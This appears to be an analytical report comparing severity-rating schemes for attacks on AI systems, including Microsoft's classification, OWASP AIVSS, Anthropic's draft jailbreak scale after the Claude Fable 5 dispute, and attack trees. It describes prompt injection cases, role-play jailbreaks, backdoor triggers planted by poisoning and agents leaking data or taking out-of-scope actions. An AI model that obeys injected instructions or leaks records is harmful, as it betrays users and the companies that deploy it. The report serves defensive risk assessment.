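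The categories also overlap. Microsoft's example of input extraction is a crafted prompt that makes a model reveal another user's input to the attacker, which is rated Important at most. The same event also fits the description of an injection that takes another user's data without a click, which is rated Critical. Two raters who agree on every fact could give different ratings because they used different tables.

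The scheme used to cover data poisoning. When Microsoft introduced the scheme in 2023, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* described a third category, model manipulation, which included data poisoning (altering training data before training) and model poisoning (tampering with the architecture, training code or training settings). Anyone reporting a backdoor had to show that it survived into the final model and that specific inputs could trigger it. Severity depended on how people used the model, and was higher if the attack could affect anyone besides the attacker.

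Microsoft's current classification has no category for data poisoning. Microsoft may classify unlisted flaws at its discretion, so a researcher who finds a poisoned dataset cannot predict its rating. The omission doesn't imply that Microsoft considers poisoning harmless.

Microsoft has also changed its position on extracting system prompts, the hidden standing instructions that developers give a model. In 2023 it listed this as a type of vulnerability, but it now says it is not one. Microsoft therefore would not assign a severity rating if a customer got a shop's chatbot to recite its instructions, although NIST counts this as prompt injection.

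### How AIVSS calculates a score

AIVSS version 0.8 starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds points for the agent's capabilities. OWASP argues that a flaw in a passive reporting tool is much worse in an agent that can read a database and email the contents to a competitor. A rater scores ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means the agent has the characteristic in a limited form.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
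|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a database |
| Language | Accepts structured input only | Ordinary language directly drives its plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Behaves the same way every time | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
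| Opacity | Leaves a full record of its decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | Uses one fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with many other agents |
| Self-modification | Has a fixed configuration | Changes its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code |

The sum of the ten values goes into the formula:

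Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported one. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. OWASP sets the mitigation factor to 1.00 by default and the threat multiplier to 0.97. It chose a high threat multiplier because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work.

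One of OWASP's worked examples is a prompt injection that gradually shifts a long-running assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate results. The attack's CVSS score is 2.1. The assistant gets 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the remaining factors, for a total of 6.5.

Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

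AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

The arithmetic is right, but two of the inputs conflict with the published definitions. OWASP scored User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but in CVSS that metric concerns people other than the attacker. Changing it to None raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score to 8.6.

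The other problem is the self-modification score. OWASP gave the assistant 1 because it updates its own goals, but OWASP's rubric reserves 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets 0.5. Using 0.5 with the original CVSS score lowers the result to 6.7, which is Medium. The other correction raises the score, and making both gives 8.5.

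When the mitigation factor is 1, the formula is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10:

AIVSS = (1 − k) × CVSS + 10k, where k = (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

If a security team scores its agent once on the ten factors and uses the same threat multiplier for every flaw in that agent, k never changes, and AIVSS ranks the flaws in the same order as CVSS. All the scores move closer to 10, and rounding may create ties. OWASP says that AIVSS can significantly reorder a CVSS ranking, but that requires k to differ between flaws or some flaws to have better defences than others. OWASP's worked examples score the ten factors again for each attack, although most of the rubric describes the agent.

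The mitigation factor has a much larger effect on the most severe attacks. Strong defences cap the score at 6.7, so no flaw can be rated High, and partial defences cap it at 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional. Since defences and known exploits both affect the result, AIVSS is closer to a measure of risk than of severity.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. Yet the AIVSS formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, even though CVSS scores have a similar limit. OWASP also tells users to treat all scores in the same severity band as equal, which greatly reduces how much of the ranking they can use.

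### Why the ranking changed between versions

OWASP released version 0.5 on July 30, 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026. Both score the same ten risks, using nearly identical scenarios. The earlier version averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum:

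AIVSS 0.5 = ((CVSS + factor sum) / 2) × threat multiplier

The middle column of the table shows the results of applying the version 0.8 formula to the inputs published in version 0.5, which separates the effect of the new formula from that of the new inputs.

| Risk | Version 0.5 | Old inputs, new formula | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an agent's tools | 8.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 7.6 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
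| Takeover of an agent that directs others | 7.2 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Failures that cascade between agents | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 6.3 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Unsafe control of critical systems | 5.8 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Manipulation of memory and context | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Compromised software supply chain | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Untraceable actions | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Manipulation of goals and instructions | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

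The new formula is enough to explain why the supply chain risk rose from eighth to joint third. The risk's CVSS score is 9.3, but its factor sum in version 0.5 was only 1, which pulled the average down to 5.0. The new formula can only add to the CVSS score before mitigation.

Takeover of a directing agent overtook tool misuse because OWASP raised the inputs to the takeover's score, which would have put it first under the old formula too. Its CVSS score rose from 8.3 to 9.4, the only CVSS score of the ten to change, and its factor sum rose from 6.5 to 9.5. New judgements and a new formula changed the order, without new evidence about attacks. The explanations beside the new values describe how the imagined attack works and cite no incidents or measurements.

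According to OWASP's advice, some of these changes in rank are not meaningful. Seven of the ten risks are now rated Critical and the other three High, so the ranking has only two severity levels. Version 0.5 had three levels, with four risks rated High, five Medium and one Low.

The ranking in version 0.5 was also partly decided in advance. OWASP says there that the factor sums were "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking". Seven of the ten published sums don't match the values listed beside them, and all seven are too high. The published sum for tool misuse, for example, is 8.5, but its values add up to 7.0. Correcting the sums leaves the order unchanged, but the published sums can't be evidence that the ranking is right, because they were adjusted to fit it.

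In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank the ten risks. They put access control first, closely followed by critical systems and the manipulation of goals and instructions. Manipulation of goals and instructions, which includes prompt injection, comes tenth in version 0.8's scores. If the risks that OWASP groups together in the survey count as ties, the rank correlation between the survey and the scores is close to zero.

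OWASP presents the survey as outside validation and points out that the average ratings were close together, spanning at most 31% of the range. It takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected. But averages can also be close together when experts disagree about how to rank the risks. OWASP would need to publish the individual rankings to show which explanation is right.

### An injection and a poisoning attack under both sets of rules

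Suppose EchoLeak and the constructed backdoor both affect an assistant with a factor sum of 6.5, as in OWASP's own example, and the two multipliers keep their default values. EchoLeak causes only a High loss of confidentiality, and the backdoor causes only a High loss of integrity. Under CVSS 4.0, each scores 8.7 in its most severe reading.

| Attack | Reading | Microsoft | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
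| EchoLeak | The employee's question is not interaction | Critical | 9.5 (Critical) |
| EchoLeak | The question is interaction (Passive in CVSS 4.0) | Important | 8.9 (High) |
| Backdoor | Low attack complexity | No entry | 9.5 (Critical) |
| Backdoor | High attack complexity | No entry | 9.3 (Critical) |

Both sets of rules lower EchoLeak by one level if the user's question counts as interaction. In that case, AIVSS ranks poisoning above injection under either reading of complexity. If the question doesn't count, the two attacks tie or injection scores 0.2 points higher, a difference OWASP tells users to ignore because both scores fall in the same band. Microsoft's rules don't rank the two attacks against each other. Under the 2023 version, the backdoor's rating would have depended on who used the model.

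The comparison is different for text planted in a database that a model searches. OWASP's example is a disgruntled employee who corrupts the database behind a public relations agent, which then leaks company data. AIVSS scores this attack 8.9 and the injection that shifts an assistant's goal 7.1, but rates both High. Microsoft's 2023 definition of data poisoning covered only training data, so Microsoft's rules would treat the planted text as an injection. Those rules rate an injection Critical if it makes the agent leak another user's data without anyone's help, and assign no severity if it only makes answers inaccurate.

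The employee's position explains much of the difference. OWASP's CVSS score is only 5.8 because the attacker needs high privileges and access to an internal network. Microsoft's injection table has no row for privileges, although a rater could consider them when judging how easy the attack is.

### Whether harmful content needs its own scale

Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, under eleven headings that include weapons, election misinformation, hate speech and inappropriate language. Each report is either in or out of scope for investigation. Microsoft considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user obtained it. The company calls this an emerging area and says it has no severity ratings for content "at this stage".

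The case for separate scales is that rating the two kinds of harm requires different facts. To rate an email theft, an analyst needs to know what the attacker took and what access the attack required. To rate a model's answer about a weapon, the analyst needs to know whether the answer is correct, how much it adds to what a library offers and what someone could do with it. A security engineer may be able to assess the theft but not the answer about the weapon.

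Jailbreaks also differ from conventional software attacks in whom they harm. In 2023, Microsoft left attacks out of scope if only the attacker saw the manipulated response, because no other user of the product was affected. That rule is sensible for software security, but it excludes most jailbreaks. Security scales give such attacks misleadingly low scores. A jailbroken chatbot with a CVSS score of 0 and a factor sum of 3 gets 2.9 from AIVSS no matter what it has written, because all 2.9 points come from the chatbot's design.

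However, a company that uses separate scales still has one budget, and someone has to decide whether the next engineer works on injection or on jailbreaks. If the official scales can't be compared, that person will compare the attacks informally, and nobody else will be able to check the reasoning. Microsoft's scheme makes comparison harder because it has no second scale. An insult and a recipe for a nerve agent can both be in scope, and the classification doesn't rank one above the other. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which followed the dispute over Claude Fable 5, addresses part of this gap.

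Some attacks are also both jailbreaks and ordinary security breaches. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker persuades a data analysis agent to play an "Unrestricted Diagnostic Tool", then asks it for password records. The role-play is the jailbreak, and the loss of the passwords is the breach. With separate scales, two teams might each rate only half of the attack, or each leave it to the other.

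*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single severity scale for agents, from L0 to L6, that grades what happened, whatever the attack is called. At L0, the agent does only what its user asked, or refuses the injected instruction. Otherwise the level depends on the agent's worst action, including whether it used special privileges, went outside the task's scope or was irreversible. L6 is for a chain of increasingly severe actions, such as sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the sent message.

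In tests of one defence on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring injection attacks, the attack success rate was zero, but this scale showed that the agent still took an action outside its permitted scope. Because the scale grades actions, it is of little use for a chatbot that only outputs text. It could unify the ratings of attacks on agents, but it would not solve the problem of the weapon instructions.

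Separate scales are better for rating individual reports because a combined score would hide which facts the rater knew. A company that has to rank whole attack classes also needs to make a value judgement about how the two scales compare and state it as a rule, for instance that the top level of content harm counts as Critical.

### Evidence on agreement between raters

Microsoft has not published a test of how often raters using its classification agree with each other. A simple table may produce better agreement than a formula with 21 inputs, because raters have fewer answers to dispute. But they could still reach different severity levels for at least two reasons. They may disagree about what counts as user interaction, and the categories of injection and input extraction overlap.

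The study by Aviv and colleagues tested whether eight raters would reproduce the AIVSS severity categories given to attacks on payment agents. It tested agreement on the final categories, not on the answers to the scoring questions behind them. OWASP has published no agreement test of its own with version 0.8. Its December survey asked contributors to rank the risks, so it did not test whether they would answer the scoring questions the same way.

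OWASP's two versions allow an informal check of the scoring, since the same project scored the same ten risks about eight months apart. Nine of the ten factors appear in both versions; version 0.8 replaced the tenth, goal-driven planning, with language. Of the 90 values for the nine shared factors, 40 changed, including 14 that went from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Three of those 14 were the values for persistence, opacity and self-modification in the shifting-goal example.

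Rater error doesn't explain all of these changes, since OWASP rewrote the rubric between versions and different people may have done the scoring. But 37 of the 40 changes were increases, which suggests that the project came to see agents as more dangerous. A company that scored one agent under version 0.5 and another under version 0.8 could easily mistake that shift for a difference between the agents.

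Models could apply some rules more consistently than people. For the scale of actions, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reports that a panel of leading models agreed closely on the order of severity with a program that calculates each level from the agent's activity log. However, the models all tended to miss the escalating chains that define L6, the most severe level.

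## The disputed Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the scale that followed

In June 2026, US officials and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about the severity of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, despite having access to the same evidence. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. The officials treated the finding as a threat to national security, while Anthropic said it involved only routine defensive work. They differed mainly over what to compare the jailbroken model with. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale that starts with that comparison, but raters who choose different comparisons can still assign very different severity levels.

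### Amazon's report and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

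The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its report to administration officials on the night of June 11, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

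Officials' reasons were mostly about the model and the company. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration also stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon declined to discuss the details publicly.

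Anthropic's reasons were about what the jailbreak had produced. At first the company called it a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only "verbal evidence". It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could also identify them. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

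Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report and that the model had given the kind of help defenders need. But Anthropic had shared the report with her, so her opinion is weaker evidence than that of a reader neither side had chosen.

The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence either side has made public, but it covers only the results in Amazon's report. It would not show whether the same bypass also worked on harder tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the officials who spoke to Axios gave no example of one. Anthropic also says weaker models "could" find the flaws, but not how often they succeeded. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is much less useful to an attacker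 than one that finds it every time.

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 complicate its case. Anthropic classes the discovery of vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, which fits its account of most of Amazon's results. But it classes exploit development as high-risk and means to block it, even when weaker models can do the same. The code in Amazon's report could belong in either category, depending on whether a rater considers it a working exploit or only a demonstration that the flaw is real.

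Neither side's later actions settle the question. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also block more harmless requests. But a company whose product is under export controls has good reason to fix even a trivial bypass. Anthropic says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that judgement is about the safeguards as a whole, which could still have one serious gap.

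In a separate dispute that month, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and a rater scores each one on four axes.

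| Axis | What the rater decides | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
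| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The rater first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 (Informational). Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level: CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

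The rater may then raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an SQL injection example found in common tutorials is CJS-0. CVSS could give both the same score.

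CJS also accounts for how reliably a jailbreak works, which the CVSS base metrics barely do. A jailbreak scores lower on ease of weaponization if it needs many retries, and lower on capability gain if it produces many wrong answers that only an expert could tell from the right ones. Anthropic distinguishes the two cases by the expertise the attacker needs, which is skill with language models in the first and knowledge of cyberattacks in the second. But an attacker who gets one working exploit in ten attempts may need both, so raters could lower either score or both.

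### Log4Shell and a baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this flaw, first in December 2021 and then today.

In the 2021 version, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak scores well above zero for capability gain. If the technique works only on this vulnerability, breadth scores 0, which lowers the total. But the rater could still raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a previously unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

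In the present-day version, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is 0 and the scoring stops at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and takes no effort to use. The model does the same thing in both versions, but the tools available to everyone else have changed.

This moving baseline suits decisions about whether to restrict a particular model. If attackers can get the same help from ten other products, shutting down one model prevents little harm. Anthropic made this argument about Amazon's report, and on Anthropic's evidence the finding would score 0 or close to it. An official who believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities would score it near 4. With the scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed to test the model on harder tasks to resolve the dispute.

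A CJS level is hard to interpret without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A rater who changes a CJS level may be responding to the release of a new model, whereas changing a CVSS base score without new information about the flaw is inconsistent. Discoverability can also change, usually in the other direction, since a secret technique scores higher once someone publishes it. Measuring whether CJS raters are consistent over time would require giving them the same baseline on both occasions.

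The moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose a new model comes out every few months, each slightly better at cyberattacks than the last, and someone jailbreaks each one. Each jailbreak adds only a little to the tools already available, so each could get a low score for capability gain. After several years, attackers might have far more powerful tools even though no single jailbreak had scored highly.

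Other measures treat the baseline differently. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for jailbreaks, describes a severity score from 0 to 10 that rises when a technique works on models from more vendors. Under CJS, working on more models could lower the score. If one technique jailbreaks five equally capable models, a rater may decide that each model adds little to what attackers can already do with the other four. Raters need a rule on whether other jailbroken models count as existing tools.

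*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models help with attack and defence, avoids the problem by grading what a model's output enables and how much work remains before an attacker could do damage. At the lowest level, the output proves that a flaw exists, for example by crashing a program, but an expert would still have to do major new research to turn it into an attack. This grade doesn't depend on what other tools can do, so it would be the same for Log4Shell in 2021 and today. The scale would also have been useful for assessing Amazon's report, because assessors would have had to ask how much more work an attacker needed to do before using the code from Fable 5.

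### Evidence for a capability gain

Measuring how far a model goes beyond existing tools can take weeks, but governments may want an answer in hours. On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic told them that day that other models could do the same, but its review of the evidence with the government and Amazon took about two weeks. A rater scoring the jailbreak on the first afternoon would have had to guess its score on the most important axis.

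Even outside researchers with more time have found the gain hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examined Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The increase could reflect a better model or organisations looking harder. Epoch AI concluded that the ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend. It found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, and most of Amazon's results were about finding flaws.

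A simpler comparison tests the same model with and without the jailbreak, leaving out other tools. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does this for eight openly available systems in eleven categories of hazard. Language models calibrated against human judgements grade the answers on two dimensions, one of which is how far an answer enables harm. This shows how a jailbreak affects the safeguards, but not whether an attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, so a model that reveals a well-known recipe could look as bad as one that reveals a new one.

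An attack's cost in dollars is easier to compare than a rater's score for ease of weaponization because costs, unlike scores, have a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models. Cost doesn't measure the value of what the attacker gets, so it could replace only part of the CJS scale.

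### Adding the four scores

CJS adds its scores and then assigns the total to levels that are supposed to rise exponentially. These two steps can fit together. Suppose the harm from a jailbreak is the product of four factors, one for each axis, and that each extra point on any axis multiplies the harm by the same number, r. With scores G, B, E and D for the four axes and a constant H₀,

Harm = H₀ × r^G × r^B × r^E × r^D = H₀ × r^(G + B + E + D).

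Each extra point in the total then multiplies the harm by r, so if every level covers the same number of points, harm would rise exponentially from one level to the next. But this assumes that a point multiplies harm equally on every axis, which may not be true. Publishing a secret technique might give it to thousands more attackers, while making it work on a second type of vulnerability might only double what each attacker can do. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit" and offers no measurements showing that the points are equivalent.

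The sum can also hide large differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has a total of 4, as does one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might let a single expert find one devastating flaw, while the second might give many people slightly better help with ordinary attacks. Both start at the same level, and a rater who thinks the first is worse has to use the rule that lets raters raise the level by judgement.

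That rule lets raters correct the formula openly instead of giving false answers to change the score, as happened in Wunder and colleagues' survey. A CJS rater who thinks a level is too low can raise it and give a reason, but one who thinks it is too high cannot lower it and may be tempted to lower an axis score instead. Raters will also differ in how readily they use their discretion, so two who agree on all four axes can still publish different levels.

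Scoring stops when capability gain is 0, which creates a jump like the one in CVSS between no impact and a Low loss. A public jailbreak that works on everything and takes no effort is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but if the gain is 1, the rater adds full marks on the other three axes. A small disagreement about existing tools can therefore change the rating a lot. Anthropic's draft doesn't specify whether a rater may use judgement to raise the rating of a jailbreak whose scoring stopped at zero.

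Averaging CJS levels is a poor way to rank groups of jailbreaks, because a group with a higher average can have a lower total harm. If each level is three times as serious as the last, levels 1 to 4 represent harms of 1, 3, 9 and 27. A group with jailbreaks at levels 4, 1 and 1 then has an average level of 2 and a total harm of 29. A group at levels 3, 2 and 2 has a higher average, 2.3, but a total harm of 15.

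### Who assigns the level

Anthropic plans to use CJS levels to decide how quickly to respond to jailbreaks, so it would be judging the urgency of its own work. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and would prefer that it belong to a body such as OWASP, which already maintains AIVSS. Outside testers describe a similar problem. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and so gives the testers' side, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

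Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than NVD did, so companies don't always rate their own flaws leniently. But a software company can usually fix a flaw like EchoLeak without withdrawing the product. A high rating for a jailbreak may lead a government to withdraw the whole model, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to prefer a low rating.

CNAS recommends that government agencies rate jailbreaks instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from different companies and assess its severity on four axes of their own.

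| Question | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks: from material already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth, across cyber tasks | Universality, across prompts and subjects |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
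| Does it work in long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth: from a single reply to extended work by an agent |

Depth could have changed ratings of Fable 5. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to multi-step agent tasks within days. That extension would raise the jailbreak's depth, but a rater using CJS would have to express it through another axis, perhaps breadth. CNAS provides no scores or formula, so its raters would have to decide how much each axis matters.

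Government raters would be independent of the developer but not necessarily neutral. Axios describes the Fable 5 episode as part of a long-running battle between the Trump administration and Anthropic. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls.

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, was working on a common scale. It proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members have included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a Frontier Model Forum report on safety frameworks. A scale from the Forum therefore depends less on any one developer, but it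 still comes from the companies whose models it would rate.

Shared ownership doesn't ensure that raters will agree. Anthropic's draft includes worked examples with intended answers, but reports no test of whether other people reach the same answers. In a fairly simple test, raters from several companies and from outside the industry could separately score the same twenty jailbreaks, using the same date and list of existing tools. A weighted kappa would be a suitable measure of agreement because the five levels are ordered. Repeating the test without the list would show how much of the disagreement comes from the baseline.

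### Comparing jailbreaks with other attacks

CJS is of little use to a team choosing between defending against jailbreaks and defending against injection. It measures what a model helps an attacker do elsewhere, whereas EchoLeak does harm by leaking a company's own documents, which may be extremely valuable without giving the attacker any new skill in cyberattacks. CVSS, in turn, leaves out most of what makes a jailbreak serious, so a CJS-4 jailbreak can score 0.0.

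CVSS and CJS both have a level called Critical, but a Critical jailbreak isn't necessarily as severe as a Critical software flaw. FIRST's experts set the CVSS categories by judging software flaws, Anthropic set the CJS levels by judging jailbreaks, and neither compared the two kinds of harm. CJS also doesn't cover jailbreaks that produce instructions for chemical or biological weapons, so it can't be used to rank all jailbreaks.

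Jailbreaks planted by poisoning are also hard to score for discoverability. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor phrase that removes every restriction on a model's help with cyberattacks. The phrase is easy to use and works on many tasks, but it would be nearly impossible for anyone else to discover, so a rater could give it 0 for discoverability. That score makes sense when the only person who knows a jailbreak is a researcher who has promised to keep it secret, but here that person is the attacker.

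## Attack trees

An analyst drawing an attack tree starts with a harm, such as the theft of customer records, and works back to the attacks that could cause it, whereas a rater using CVSS or the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale starts with an attack and judges how bad it is. Because the tree starts from a harm, it can include injection, jailbreaks and poisoning together, and the analyst can compare them by the same measure. But the ranking depends on which harm the analyst chose, and a single uncertain estimate can reverse it.

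### How a tree works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the method with the example of a safe. The root, at the top of the tree, is the attacker's goal of opening the safe. Below it are four ways to reach the goal: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of them is enough, so the root is an OR node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The analyst keeps dividing attacks into steps until none is worth dividing further, and these final steps are the leaves.

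The analyst then gives every leaf a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its children, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the attacker switches to another method, presumably threats, which costs $60,000.

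*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) gave the method a formal basis. The first three rows of the table are among its examples, and the last row applies the same approach to probability.

| Value at each leaf | OR node | AND node | Result at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Sum | Cost of the cheapest attack |
| Skill required | Lowest | Highest | Least skill that is enough |
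| Damage | Highest | Sum | Damage from the worst attack |
| Chance of success | Highest | Product | Chance of the likeliest attack |

### When the arithmetic is valid

Mauw and Oostdijk define a tree's meaning as the set of attacks it describes, where each attack is a collection of leaves. Trees with different shapes can describe the same set. For example, one analyst might list three steps for stealing a password by watching someone type: approach the victim, make small talk and observe the keystrokes. Another might group the first two under "prepare the victim". Both trees should give the same result, and Mauw and Oostdijk show that they will if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication does over addition.

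Taking the product at AND nodes and the highest chance at OR nodes meets this condition, because p × max(q, r) = max(pq, pr). An analyst might instead want the chance that at least one route succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r) for two independent routes, but that rule fails the condition. Suppose an attacker needs step A and then either B or C, and each step has a 0.5 chance of success. If the analyst draws A once, above the choice between B and C, the result is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. If the analyst draws two full routes, A with B and A with C, each has a chance of 0.25 and the result is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The first answer is right because A either works or fails for both routes together. Two analysts who agree about every attack and every number can therefore get different results if they draw the tree differently.

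Multiplying the success probabilities of a route's steps also assumes that the steps are independent. The chance that A and B both succeed is P(A) × P(B) only if success at A doesn't change the chance of success at B. Otherwise it is P(A) × P(B given A), so an analyst should estimate each step's chance of success as if the earlier steps had worked. This is easy to forget because a basic attack tree doesn't show the order of the steps or any causal links between them.

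The chances of success at different steps of an attack on a language model are often correlated. A company that filters incoming text poorly may also give its agent too many permissions, so an attack that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. The correlation can also be negative, because the model may be less likely to follow an instruction subtle enough to get past a filter.

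### Customer records leaving a company

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. A company's assistant processes staff email and also chats with customers. It has staff permissions when it handles email, but in a chat it can normally see only that customer's records. An attacker wants to get other customers' records out of the company. Each number is the chance that a step succeeds, given that someone attempts the attack and the earlier steps have worked.

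| Route | Steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The assistant reads the attacker's text (0.8), obeys it (0.1) and is able to send records out (0.5) | 0.04 |
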